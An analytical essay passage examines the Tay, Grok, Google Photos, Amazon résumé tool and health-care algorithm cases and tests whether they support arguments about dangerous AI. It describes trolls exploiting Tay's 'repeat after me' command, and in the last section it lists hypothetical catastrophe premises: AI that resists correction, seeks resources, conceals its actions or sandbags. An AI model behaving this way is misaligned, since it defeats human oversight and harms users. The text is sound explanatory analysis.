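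Plenty of other coverage went much further and treated Tay as evidence that AI could go horribly wrong and "kill us all", according to The Irish Times' *Social media teaches Microsoft AI important lesson*. The newspaper disagreed, saying the incident showed only that technology is as good as the people who program it. Some outlets were plainly joking. Despite its headline, WGBH's *Microsoft chatbot snafu shows our robot overlords aren't ready yet* (2016) warned that companies should expect trolls if they put a bot on the internet.

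### Two faults in one chatbot

Tay's ideal specification, unlike most, is fairly easy to reconstruct. Microsoft wanted a bot that would learn young people's slang and jokes but not their slurs. The design specification, which is what Microsoft built in, consisted of the public data, the comedians' material, whatever Tay took from its users, and some rules.

Those rules did cover some kinds of abuse. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) reported that Tay apparently had no filters for specific terms, but Lee wrote of "a lot of filtering", and sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that there were filters for vulgarity. Tay also had prepared answers on a few sensitive topics, such as the death of Eric Garner after New York police put him in a chokehold. Microsoft seems to have left out a rule against posting abuse just because a stranger asks for it, which any human employee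 would take for granted. The "repeat after me" command was a specification failure because it repeated what users told it to, as its name implied, but the result was not what Microsoft wanted.

Tay's behavior was also a robustness failure. Friendly users who typed "repeat after me" would have got their own friendly sentences back, so the missing rule did little harm until people exploited it. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for this one. Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, credited the company with taking responsibility for its mistake but thought it should have known better, because the established state of the art was higher.

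Neither diagnosis fits the unprompted replies as well, because only Microsoft could say where Tay learned them. If the Gervais joke was already in the public data, Microsoft chose or cleaned its examples badly, and no attack was needed. If trolls added it on the day, they corrupted the examples from outside.

These replies do show why the missing rule would have been hard to write. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar suggested a blacklist of terms, a narrower range of replies, or human moderators for the first few days, even if that slowed Tay down. A blacklist would have caught many of the slurs Tay echoed, but not "It was made up", which contains no offensive word and is abusive only as an answer to a question about the Holocaust. To catch that reply, a filter would have to consider both the question and what people know about the subject. This is a small, real example of what alignment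 writers mean when they say human values are hard to put into a formula.

Tay is much poorer evidence about machines acquiring bad goals. Repeating a user's sentence doesn't show that Tay had learned a goal or value, since it would presumably have repeated a cake recipe just as readily. Even its other tweets expressed no consistent view. Within 15 hours it had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also declared "i love feminism now", and The Verge concluded that it had no coherent ideology. The boat-racing program, by contrast, kept returning to the same scoring loop. Tay's behavior also differs from emergent misalignment, a later finding in which language models trained on one narrow kind of bad output start to behave badly on unrelated subjects.

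Designers can still learn from Tay that people leave out rules that seem too obvious to state, and that strangers will find the gaps. A company that lets a system learn from the public also lets the public decide part of the system's specification. Another chatbot illustrates this second point better than Tay does, though the example rests on the word of its anonymous developer. Exploring Possibility Space quotes his comment that the bot became "casually racist" a day or two after he switched it on. Using his logs, he traced its hostility towards Asian people to a single user. After some months of other conversation the bot had improved, but it still said something racist from time to time.

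### Grok in July 2025

Commentators recalled Tay in July 2025, when Grok, the chatbot run by Elon Musk's company xAI on X (formerly Twitter), praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that had been live for about 16 hours. It said the update included old instructions not to worry about offending "politically correct" people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok then echoed the extremist views in some users' posts.

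Tay and Grok both echoed hostile users on the same platform. But xAI blamed Grok's behavior on instructions the company had given it to match users' tone, not on the underlying language model. If that account is accurate, Grok is the clearer specification failure, because xAI caused the problem by adding instructions, whereas Microsoft had failed to include a rule that Tay needed.

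## Google Photos and the cost of a wrong label

Nobody was trying to make Google Photos misbehave when it mislabelled Jacky Alciné's pictures in June 2015. Alciné, a 22-year-old freelance web developer, was scrolling through his photos on the evening of 28 June when he noticed that the app had started sorting them by subject. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), it had correctly recognised his brother's graduation but had labelled a series of concert photos of Alciné and a friend, both Black, "gorilla". Racists have compared Black people to apes for centuries, and Alciné complained to Google on Twitter.

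Yonatan Zunger, a senior Google engineer, replied soon afterwards. He called the error "100% not OK" and said it had been high on his list of bugs "you 'never' want to see happen", according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. WNYC says Google resolved the problem within 14 hours. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, says the first fix did not work and Google then stopped using the gorilla tag.

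Google had some warning of this problem. In May, the month Google launched the app, the photo site Flickr drew criticism because its automatic tagger had labeled Black people "ape" and "animal", according to The Guardian's *Google says sorry for racist auto-tag in photo app* (2015).

### Eight years without gorillas

Zunger promised longer-term fixes, but the emergency fix remained in place. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test of the app with 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles without trouble, but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Searches for baboons, gibbons and orangutans worked, as did searches for capuchin and colobus monkeys that left out the word "monkey". WIRED also uploaded 20 photos of chimps and gorillas and could retrieve some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo".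 A Google spokesperson confirmed that the company was blocking the four terms.

Five years later, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported a new test with 44 images. By then Google Photos couldn't find baboons or orangutans either, so the block had apparently grown. The only primates it recognised were lemurs. Apple's photo app had the same gap, and returned results for "gorilla" only when the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Amazon's app returned various primates for the same search, while Microsoft's OneDrive couldn't find any animal.

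Google's software can very probably recognise a gorilla. When the reporters gave a picture of one to Google Lens, the company's tool for searching the web with a picture, Lens brought up photos of other gorillas but did not name the animal. Google told The New York Times it had decided that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, had supported removing the label, at least for a while. She pointed out that people rarely need an app to label a gorilla, whereas a mistake perpetuates a harmful stereotype.

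The app's current behavior is less clear. An undated page, Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, says the block is still in place "nearly a decade later" but doesn't describe a test. In May 2024 Google announced a new way to search the app with its Gemini models, which Selier (2024), in *Ask Photos*, called a major upgrade. The 2023 results may therefore be out of date.

### Too few photos of Black people

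Most retellings attribute the error to the training data. The Alignment Forum's *Book Review* of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* says the classifier labeled Black people as gorillas because its training set contained so few photos of Black people, and it gives the obvious remedy of adding more.

An image classifier learns what a person looks like from photos that people have labelled. If nearly all of those photos show light-skinned people, the classifier can learn to rely on features that go with light skin. A dark-skinned face in a dim concert hall has fewer of those features, so the classifier underestimates the probability of "person" and overestimates that of another label.

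The best evidence for this explanation came from two former Google employees who had worked on the technology. They told The New York Times that the company hadn't put enough photos of Black people into the training collection, and that too few employees had tried the feature before launch, so nobody discovered the problem. Their account is first-hand, but it is anonymous and came eight years after the event. A later case supports their point about testing. Google's Nest security camera also mistook some Black people for animals, but the company found the error in internal tests and fixed it before the product reached users.

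Google has since acknowledged in general terms that computer vision tends to work less well for people with darker skin unless developers deliberately build and test it for a broad range of skin tones. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a small experiment in which his team at AlgorithmWatch ran cartoon characters through Google Vision, a later Google product that labels images online. In most cases, darkening a character's skin with an overlay made the service label it an animal instead of a human. The skin tone must have caused the change, because the rest of the picture was the same.

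But a result like that doesn't show why skin tone has this effect. Kayser-Bril lists three possibilities: the training set may contain few Black people, the people who tagged it may have used racist tropes, or the engineers may not have designed the model for fairness. He concludes that nobody can identify the precise causes without an independent audit.

Zunger's own explanation in 2015 was also more complicated. According to The Guardian, he said that obscured faces can cause such problems, and that different skin tones and lighting need different contrast processing. He added that Google used to tag people of all races as dogs, "for similar reasons". If he was right, the app generally had trouble telling people from animals, and dark skin made it worse. Apple's software seems to have had similar trouble, since one of Kayser-Bril's white colleagues said it had labelled her children "Animal".

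If a photo app labels a white family "dog," they will probably laugh about it. The error is much the same kind as the one the classifier made with Alciné, but the harm is very different, and adding more training photos would not give the classifier information about that difference.

### When every mistake costs the same

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote the leading AI textbook with Peter Norvig, based his diagnosis on this difference. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* took his *Human Compatible* (2019) as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about. In *Human Compatible*, Russell acknowledged that the public did not know exactly how the gorilla error came about. Zunger's tweets offered only a partial explanation. But Russell suspected the loss function, the rule that assigns a numerical penalty to each kind of error a model can make.

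The simplest loss function penalizes every wrong label equally. The BBC noted that in May 2015 Google Photos was also tagging dogs as horses, a mistake that a uniform loss function would penalize as much as labeling a person a gorilla.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives a photo of a person a probability of 0.80 for "gorilla", 0.19 for "person" and 0.01 for everything else. It can choose a label or answer "don't know", which has a loss of 0.3 because an unsorted photo is a small nuisance. The expected loss of an answer is the sum of the losses for each way it could be wrong, each multiplied by its probability. The classifier picks the answer with the lowest expected loss.

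| Answer | Expected loss if every error costs 1 | Expected loss if calling a person a gorilla costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| "Gorilla" | 0.19 + 0.01 = 0.20 | 190 + 0.01 = 190.01 |
| "Person" | 0.80 + 0.01 = 0.81 | 0.81 |
| "Other" | 0.80 + 0.19 = 0.99 | 0.99 |
| "Don't know" | 0.30 | 0.30 |

When the penalties are equal, "gorilla" is the best answer. If the penalty for calling a person a gorilla is 1,000, "gorilla" becomes by far the worst answer and "don't know" becomes the best. The probabilities are the same in both columns, so the classifier still estimates that the photo probably shows a gorilla, but a 19% chance of insulting somebody is now far too high. Engineers could make this change without new training photos, since it affects only how the system uses its estimates.

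But the change works only if the probability estimates are reasonably good. Suppose the training data are so poor that the classifier gives "person" a probability of 0.0001 and "other" 0.01. The expected loss of "gorilla" is then 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11, which is below 0.3, so the classifier again chooses the offensive label despite the enormous penalty. With these numbers, this happens whenever the probability of "person" falls below about 0.0003. A classifier trained on few photos of people like Alciné might well give an estimate that low.

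The engineers could raise the penalty to a million. But the classifier would then withhold the label from many photos of real gorillas, because it can seldom be certain enough that a photo doesn't show a person. If the penalty is high enough, the classifier never applies the label "gorilla". Google got the same result by blocking the word. Its spokesman justified the block by comparing benefit and harm, which is how one would set the penalty.

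Google later restricted a different label without removing it. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch revealed that one of Google's services had labelled an image of a dark-skinned hand holding an infrared thermometer "gun", but had labelled the same image "tool" when a light overlay covered the hand. Google apologised, and now shows "gun" only when the software's confidence is very high. The company therefore requires more evidence for "gun" than for "tool", and an unequal loss function would have the same effect.

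Russell had no inside evidence about Google's loss function. In his slides he says only that the standard approach "typically" uses equal costs. Zunger's remark about bugs one never wants to see shows that at least one senior engineer considered some mistakes far worse than others, but not whether the loss function reflected that judgment. If it didn't, Google's design specification differed from its ideal specification in the way Russell suggests.

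The two diagnoses are therefore compatible, though the data problem is better documented because of the former employees' testimony. Poor data would explain why the classifier gave "gorilla" a high probability, and treating all errors as equally bad would explain why the app showed Alciné the label instead of leaving the photo unsorted. Google also said it had diversified its image datasets, yet the block was still there in 2023. Mitchell explained that better data might not be enough because Google has billions of users, so even an error that affects one in a billion will eventually happen, and a single mistake can have "massive social ramifications".

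The diagnosis a writer chooses also affects what the incident is an example of. In Russell's version, it is a specification failure. In the data version, it is a specification failure only if the training data count as part of the design specification, and is otherwise closer to a robustness failure.

### A million costs to set

An engineer who accepts Russell's diagnosis still has to decide how heavily to penalize each mistake. With *n* labels, each can be mistaken for *n* − 1 others, so there are *n*(*n* − 1) penalties to set. That is 6 for three labels and 999,000 for 1,000. Each pair of labels needs two penalties because labeling a person a gorilla is much worse than labeling a gorilla a person, which is embarrassing at worst.

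Most wrong labels do little harm, but the seriously harmful ones are hard to identify in advance. Flickr's tagger labelled pictures of concentration camps "jungle gym" and "sport". Anyone can see that this is terrible, but an engineer going through a list of a thousand labels might never have thought of the combination. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, told WNYC that people would need to give the machine "thousands or millions of examples" to catch every kind of error.

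Some offensive labels are also hard to count as errors. In the AlgorithmWatch experiment, Google Vision labelled darker-skinned characters "Mammals" but not lighter-skinned ones. As Kayser-Bril admits, the label is biologically correct. It is insulting because Google otherwise seems to use it only for animals, and because the service applied it by skin colour. A table of costs for mistaking one thing for another has no obvious entry for a true label given only to some people.

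Russell proposed a system that does not need the whole table filled in. The slides for an early 2019 version of his talk *Provably Beneficial AI* contrast an "old" approach, in which engineers fix the costs, with a "new" one, in which the system treats the costs as unknown. The new system starts with a probability distribution over possible loss functions. It labels the pictures that are safe to label, answers "don't know" for others, and uses active learning, which means asking people the questions whose answers will teach it most.

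Suppose the system assigns a 99.9% probability to calling a person a gorilla being an ordinary mistake with a cost of 1, and a 0.1% probability to it having a cost of 1,000. The expected cost of that mistake is about 2. For the earlier photo, which has a 19% chance of showing a person, the expected loss of "gorilla" is then roughly 0.19 × 2 + 0.01 = 0.39. This is more than the 0.3 for "don't know", so a 0.1% chance of a very high cost is enough to make the system withhold the label. If it is instead 99% sure that a picture shows a poodle and the only alternative is another breed, it can use the label "poodle", because even a cost of 10 would give an expected loss of only 0.1.

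The system can then ask somebody how bad the gorilla mistake would be. Russell's slide calls the distribution "structured", which matters because one answer can change the estimates for related errors. If 200 of the 1,000 labels are animals, a person who says that calling people animals is a serious insult has in effect rated 200 errors at once. This makes Bengio's millions of examples seem less daunting, although somebody still has to build a structure that groups the errors sensibly. The system also has to ask people who will recognise the insult.

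Russell's remedy shares the weakness of a fixed penalty because it relies on the classifier's probabilities. If the system calculates a near-zero probability that a photo shows a person, it also calculates a low risk and doesn't ask. Christian's remedy handles this case better because his system would not label an unfamiliar picture, however high its confidence in the label, but a cautious photo app would need both checks.

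Either check could also leave Black users with worse service. A classifier trained on few dark-skinned faces will probably have low confidence on more of their photos and return "don't know" more often. That is much better than an insult, but it would make their albums harder to search than everyone else's, so developers would still have a reason to collect better data.

### The photo example in Russell's talks

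Russell gave versions of the same talk for years, and the photo example was added to the text of his slides, expanded, and later dropped. (He may have mentioned it aloud or shown it in a picture when it wasn't in the text.) It isn't in the text of the slides for Russell's *AI*, a 2016 workshop talk subtitled "The Story So Far". Those slides include the question "Are gorillas glad they created humans?", but that line is about what happens to a species when a more intelligent one appears. Russell also argued there, without giving an example, that even "subintelligent" systems need to share human values and that companies have strong economic incentives to make sure they do.

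Russell's January 2017 slides for *Provably Beneficial AI*, the first version under that title, repeat the point about subintelligent systems under the heading "Reasons for optimism" and follow it with a question: "are all photo misclassification costs equal?" Russell used the Google Photos incident as evidence that companies would have commercial reasons to solve the problem long before anyone built a superintelligent machine. The next slide is a mock headline about a deranged robot that cooks the family's cat for dinner, an error that would presumably do even more damage to a company's business.

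By early 2019 Russell had expanded the single line into its own slide, contrasting old and new approaches. The old approach ends with a company spending millions on a public relations disaster, a figure for which he gave no source. The slide comes after his three principles for AI: a robot should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and learn about them from human behaviour. He then discusses a robot that fetches coffee and one that could disable its own off-switch. In the off-switch example, a robot that is certain of its objective has a reason to prevent people from stopping it, while an uncertain one has a reason to let them. The photo classifier introduces the same idea in a much simpler system, which holds back because it is unsure what people would mind.

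Russell was also criticising his own textbook. In the slides just before the photo example, he notes that the first three editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Norvig, were based on the assumption that people give the machine its objective. The fourth edition was to treat the objective as something the machine cannot observe directly and has to infer.

The incident no longer appears in the slides for Russell's September 2020 talk, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*. His present-day example of a badly chosen objective is social media. A recommendation algorithm built to maximize clicks can learn what people want, but it can also get more clicks by making people more predictable. Russell wrote that better AI would make the outcome worse.

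He did not say on the slides why he changed examples, but the new one better suits his argument about increasingly capable machines. A more powerful recommendation algorithm with the wrong objective could manipulate people more effectively, whereas a better image classifier would mistake fewer people for gorillas even if its loss function still treated every error as equal.

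## Amazon's résumé tool and learning from past decisions

Unlike a photo classifier, a hiring program that predicts whom a company hired in the past can become more harmful as it gets more accurate. This is the usual explanation of what went wrong with Amazon's résumé tool, though nearly everything the public knows about it comes from one news article.

In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, published by Reuters on 10 October 2018, Jeffrey Dastin reported that Amazon had been building programs to review résumés since 2014. His sources were five unnamed people familiar with the project. They described a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people and wanted software to search the web for promising candidates. The experimental tool gave candidates one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products on Amazon. One source said people wanted an engine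 that would take 100 résumés and pick out the top five, "and we'll hire those".

The team built 500 models, each for a particular job and location, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for software developers and other technical posts were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. They favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on male engineers' résumés.

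Amazon edited the programs to treat those terms neutrally. The sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't find another discriminatory way to sort people. Fortune's retelling the same day (2018) went further, saying the team had decided it was impossible to stop the system from discriminating. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, after executives lost hope for the project.

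Nobody has shown that Amazon rejected any applicant because of the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

Besides bias, the sources described problems with the underlying data that led the models to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The results were almost random by the time Amazon shut the project down. Retellings tend to omit this, including Janelle Shane's, in which Amazon gave up the tool when it discovered the discrimination.

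### How a word acquires a penalty

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 old résumés and a record of whom it hired. Fifty of the résumés contain the word "women's", and the company hired 5 of those applicants. It hired 285 of the other 950.

A logistic regression is a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights for the words on a résumé and converts the total into a probability. The weights are based on odds, meaning the number of people hired divided by the number rejected. For applicants with "women's" on their résumés the odds are 5/45, or about 0.11, and for everyone else they are 285/665, or about 0.43. If the model looks at that word alone, its weight is the natural logarithm of one divided by the other:

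ln[(5/45) / (285/665)] ≈ −1.35

The model now gives an applicant with the word a 10% chance and any other applicant a 30% chance, which matches the company's record, though nobody wrote a rule about women. The same arithmetic explains why Amazon's models, as Dastin's article reports, gave little importance to common programming skills. A term that nearly every applicant lists does little to separate the people a company hired from those it rejected.

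Deleting "women's" doesn't solve the problem, because other words carry some of the same information. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 applicants were women, and that the company hired 20 of them and 270 of the 800 men. Half the men and a fifth of the women wrote "executed", which had no effect on anyone's chances. The company therefore hired 139 of the 440 people who used the word and 151 of the 560 who didn't. A model that looks only at "executed" gives it a weight of about +0.22, because men use it more often. That weight is small, but a model with 50,000 terms can add up many like it.

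The company in this example wanted to know which applicants would do the job well. It had no record of that for most of them, so it used "was hired" as a proxy label. The model predicts this label accurately, but the label itself is the problem, so better prediction would only reproduce the old hiring decisions more closely.

### The label nobody has reported

Dastin writes that Amazon's models learned from patterns in résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men, but he never says what label Amazon used. Other writers have given different accounts of the training. According to IMD's *Amazon's sexist hiring algorithm could still be better than a human*, the tool learned from every CV the company received. Shane said that Amazon had trained it on the résumés of people it had hired. Rachel Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary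 for the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that a tool looking for résumés like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the existing workforce.

These versions imply different faults. In the hired-or-rejected model above, the word "women's" is penalized only because the company hired applicants with it on their résumés at a lower rate than everyone else. A shortage of women alone would not create the penalty. If the company had hired 15 of those 50 applicants, their odds would be 15/35, the same as everyone else's, and the word's weight would be zero.

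A model that looks for people who resemble past applicants can penalise the word "women's" even if every past decision was fair. Suppose the word appears on 5% of the résumés the company received but 10% of those its software finds on the web. A model trained to tell the two groups apart would give the word a weight of ln[(5/95)/(10/90)], or about −0.75.

Amazon's tool may have copied biased decisions, or it may have copied only the makeup of a mostly male pool of applicants. The popular summary is that the system learned to prefer men because most of the résumés came from men, which fits the second explanation better. But writers who use the tool as an example of a machine inheriting its makers' prejudice are relying on the first explanation.

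### Asking for the wrong thing

Shane told her TED audience that the AI didn't know it wasn't supposed to copy this particular thing it had seen humans do. She said it had technically done what Amazon asked, but people had "accidentally asked it to do the wrong thing". She had already made the same point with a program that named paint colours. She thought she was asking it for nice names, but she had really asked it to imitate the letter combinations in a list. In her view, people often give an AI the wrong task through the data, so she was using "specification" in the broad sense that includes training examples.

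Two TED speakers had described similar hiring programs before the Amazon story was public. In *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important* (2016), the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci imagined a system that learns from data on previous employees and looks for people like the company's high performers. She worried less about a visible preference for men than about what such a system might infer. A friend of hers had built a program that used social media data to predict depression months before any symptoms. Tufekci asked a senior manager at a very large company how she would know if her hiring software was weeding out people likely to become depressed, or women likely to become pregnant in the next year or two. The manager said she didn't want to hear another word about it.

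Looking for a word like "women's" would not reveal that fault, because the program has no variable labelled "risk of pregnancy". Tufekci pointed out that counting the men and women it selects might not reveal it either, since the numbers could be balanced.

Cathy O'Neil's *The era of blind faith in big data must end*, from April 2017, gives an example much closer to Amazon's tool, in which Fox News replaces its hiring process with an algorithm. More than 20 women had complained of sexual harassment by the network's founder, Roger Ailes, and said they had not been allowed to succeed there. The algorithm would learn from 21 years of applications, with success defined as staying four years and getting at least one promotion. O'Neil said both choices sound reasonable, but the algorithm would filter out women because they don't look like the people who succeeded in the past.

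In *TED Talks on Algorithms suprisingly bad* (2017), a blogger described giving up on the talk at about this point and accused O'Neil of wild overgeneralisation. The criticism is partly right, since a model like the one above lowers some women's scores rather than rejecting all women. But a lower score can be enough to exclude someone. If an employer gives that model 100 résumés, 5 of which contain "women's", and takes only the top five, all five will come from the other 95.

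O'Neil's talk is also the better guide to the mistake, because she separated the data from the "definition of success" and wanted people to check each of them. Shane's version doesn't separate them, which makes it easier to remember but harder to act on. An engineer who hears that the data were at fault might collect more women's résumés, which would do little good if the label recorded decisions that were unfair to women.

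### Whose wishes count

Shane's reading fits the penalty for "women's" well, assuming Amazon had previously hired fewer of the people who used the word. It doesn't fit the near-random recommendations. A program that recommends unqualified people for all kinds of jobs isn't doing what anyone asked, even by accident. This looks more like an ordinary case of poor data and a model that didn't work.

The reading also assumes that Amazon wanted something other than what it got, and there is some evidence for this. Amazon edited the programs when it found the bias, and one of Dastin's sources said that a new team in Edinburgh was trying again with a focus on diversity. (A leaked memo described in ERE (2022), a trade publication for recruiters, covers a later Amazon system called Automated Applicant Evaluation.) If Amazon wanted fair hiring, then its ideal specification differed from what it built,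 and "they asked for the wrong thing" is a fair description.

But suppose the company's recruiters had been turning down good women for ten years. The tool then matched the company's actual practice, but not what its executives said they wanted or what its engineers assumed they were building. If alignment means getting a system to do what its designers or users want, an employer who openly preferred men and got a program that favored men would have no alignment problem. The women it rejected would still face discrimination, but this definition leaves them out because they are neither designers nor users.

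O'Neil illustrated this point with her family's dinners. She considers a meal a success if her children eat vegetables, while her youngest son would prefer to judge it by whether he got lots of Nutella. Her definition prevails because she is in charge. Even a technically perfect dinner-planning program would have to use someone's definition of success, and data on past dinners could not show whose it should use. Similarly, data on past hiring decisions cannot settle a dispute about whether those decisions were fair.

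### Cost as a stand-in for need

A health-care algorithm provides much better evidence of what a proxy label can do. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, draws on the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, and on the later health of the people it scored. No outsider has had this information for Amazon's tool. Health systems use such software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

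The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' costs that year were $5,147 and white patients' were $4,995.

Costs differ from needs, however. Among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost on average $1,801 less a year, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. To simulate a fairer cut-off, the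 researchers replaced healthier white patients above it with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models the same way on the same hospital's data, changing only the label. The table shows who each model placed in about the top 3%.

| What the model predicts | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
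|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients but misses some high-cost patients. This experiment shows directly that the choice of label mattered. Nobody outside Amazon could run the same experiment on the résumé tool.

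This case also raises the question of whose wishes count. An insurer that only wanted to find expensive patients could say that it had asked for the right thing. *Introducing the Team Card*, a later paper on governing medical AI, describes the underlying choice as between cutting costs and widening access to care. SCAN Health Plan's slides about the study note that the algorithm predicted costs accurately, "exactly as we designed it to do", which is nearly the same as Shane's line about Amazon.

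But Obermeyer and colleagues argued that avoidable cost might be a better label than total cost even for an insurer trying to save money, because the programmes mainly prevent medical crises and increase some other kinds of spending. The manufacturer's response also suggests that it had not wanted the result. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. "They asked for the wrong thing" describes this case better than Amazon's, because the manufacturer began to change its request after being shown the difference.

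The study also gives reason to doubt the defence that recruiters never relied on the tool alone. Doctors made the final decisions about many of these patients, and they could see both the score and the medical records. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If the hospital had chosen people at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the bias.

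Hiring has no label as good as a count of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that hiring algorithms predict employment decisions or supervisors' ratings, and that racial and gender bias affects both. O'Neil's measure, promotion, depends partly on whether the workplace supports the employee. Employers also never find out how rejected applicants would have done. O'Neil suggested using the blind orchestra audition as a model. The judges decide in advance that only the sound matters, and a screen keeps them from seeing the musician. Few jobs let applicants do the actual work in a short, anonymous audition, and a résumé is a poor substitute.

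## From a biased classifier to a dangerous machine: testing the argument

Amazon's résumé tool and the health-care algorithm could treat a great many people unfairly, but neither did anything except produce scores. Writers who used cases like these to explain the danger of far more capable AI relied on a continuity argument, usually without spelling it out. It lies behind Piper's description of biased predictions as the big worry "writ small", and behind Christian's view of fairness and safety as one project. In full, it has four premises:

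1. The system met its specification but did not do what people wanted.
2. This gap comes from the way engineers build learning systems, and not just from one team's carelessness.
3. The gap persists as systems become more capable.
4. The same gap does more harm in a more capable system.

If all four are true, engineers who keep building more capable systems in the same way should expect worse failures.

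The incidents support, to varying degrees, the claim that systems met their specifications and still disappointed people. The health-care algorithm is the clearest case. Tay's "repeat after me" command also fits, as does the Amazon hiring tool's penalty for the word "women's", if the tool's label was what most people assume. Google Photos fits only if the fault lay in the loss function, or if the training photos count as part of the specification.

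The evidence for blaming the way engineers build such systems is weaker. A chatbot, a photo app and a résumé ranker are very different products, yet the builders of each relied on examples or a measurable stand-in for what they wanted. That is some evidence against the method, but writers picked these cases because they had gone wrong, and nobody counted the learning systems that worked acceptably. The failures also have more ordinary explanations, such as a command that nobody had tested properly or a shortage of photos of Black people.

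The incidents provide almost no evidence about more capable systems. Testing whether the gap persists would require improving a system without changing its specification. Greater accuracy would probably help a photo app but make a hiring model worse, so the result depends on whether the original fault was in the system's skill or its target. These programs could also only post, label or rate, so they give little indication of how much harm a more capable one could do.

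### What a catastrophe would also require

Worse failures are still not a catastrophe. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) treats dangerous capability, misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate steps in the argument, and evidence for one of these isn't evidence for the others. The catastrophic version needs several further premises that no biased classifier displays:

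- The system pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions now for what they make possible later.
- It seeks resources, such as money, computing power or access to other machines, because these help with almost any goal.
- It resists correction, since it can't reach its goal if people switch it off or change what it is aiming at.
- It conceals what it is doing for as long as people could still stop it.
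- The harm is impossible to undo, so nobody gets to fix the specification and try again.

Piper made most of the same points in her explainer, with different examples. She described a system that avoids making people nervous, pretends to be less able than it is, and emails copies of itself to other computers. She also claimed that goal-driven systems already preserve themselves and accumulate resources, in the form of "weird glitches in games". Her examples don't show this. A simulated creature that grows into a tall pole is exploiting a badly chosen measurement, which is a real problem but not evidence that it is trying to preserve itself.

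Microsoft switched Tay off twice, and Amazon switched off its résumé tool. Neither program could prevent this. That is mildly reassuring about chatbots and résumé tools, but it is no evidence about a system that could predict a shutdown and try to prevent it.

### Too stupid, not too clever

Several writers drew nearly the opposite lesson from such failures. In the book extract in Outlook Business' *The Weird World of AI*, Shane writes that the danger of AI is that it is "not smart enough". She mentions prejudiced parole, loan and résumé software, and complains that companies advertise AI as impartial when its behaviour is measurably biased. On this reading, Amazon's tool was a crude word-matching program that the company had hoped to trust with hiring, rather than a precursor to a machine that outwits people.

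Marcus and Davis held much the same view, writing that their biggest fear was not of machines turning people into paper clips, but "that our aspirations for AI will exceed our grasp". *AI's Trust Problem*, on Matt Turck's blog, quotes them pointing out that robots still struggled with doorknobs. They compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about traffic accidents in the fourteenth century, when good hygiene would have helped more. According to Shortform's *Rebooting AI Summary*, they worried instead about ceding power to unreliable systems that don't understand the world.

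The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell also belongs in this group, with some qualification. Goodreads' *Artificial Intelligence Quotes* includes a remark from her 2019 book, borrowed from the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, that the real problem with computers is that "they’re too stupid and they’ve already taken over the world". But her best-known argument against Russell is about what a truly intelligent machine would be like. An essay in Communications of the ACM is closer to Shane's position. It accepts that general AI is possible in principle but treats people's tendency to ascribe too much intelligence to narrow systems as a much more pressing problem.

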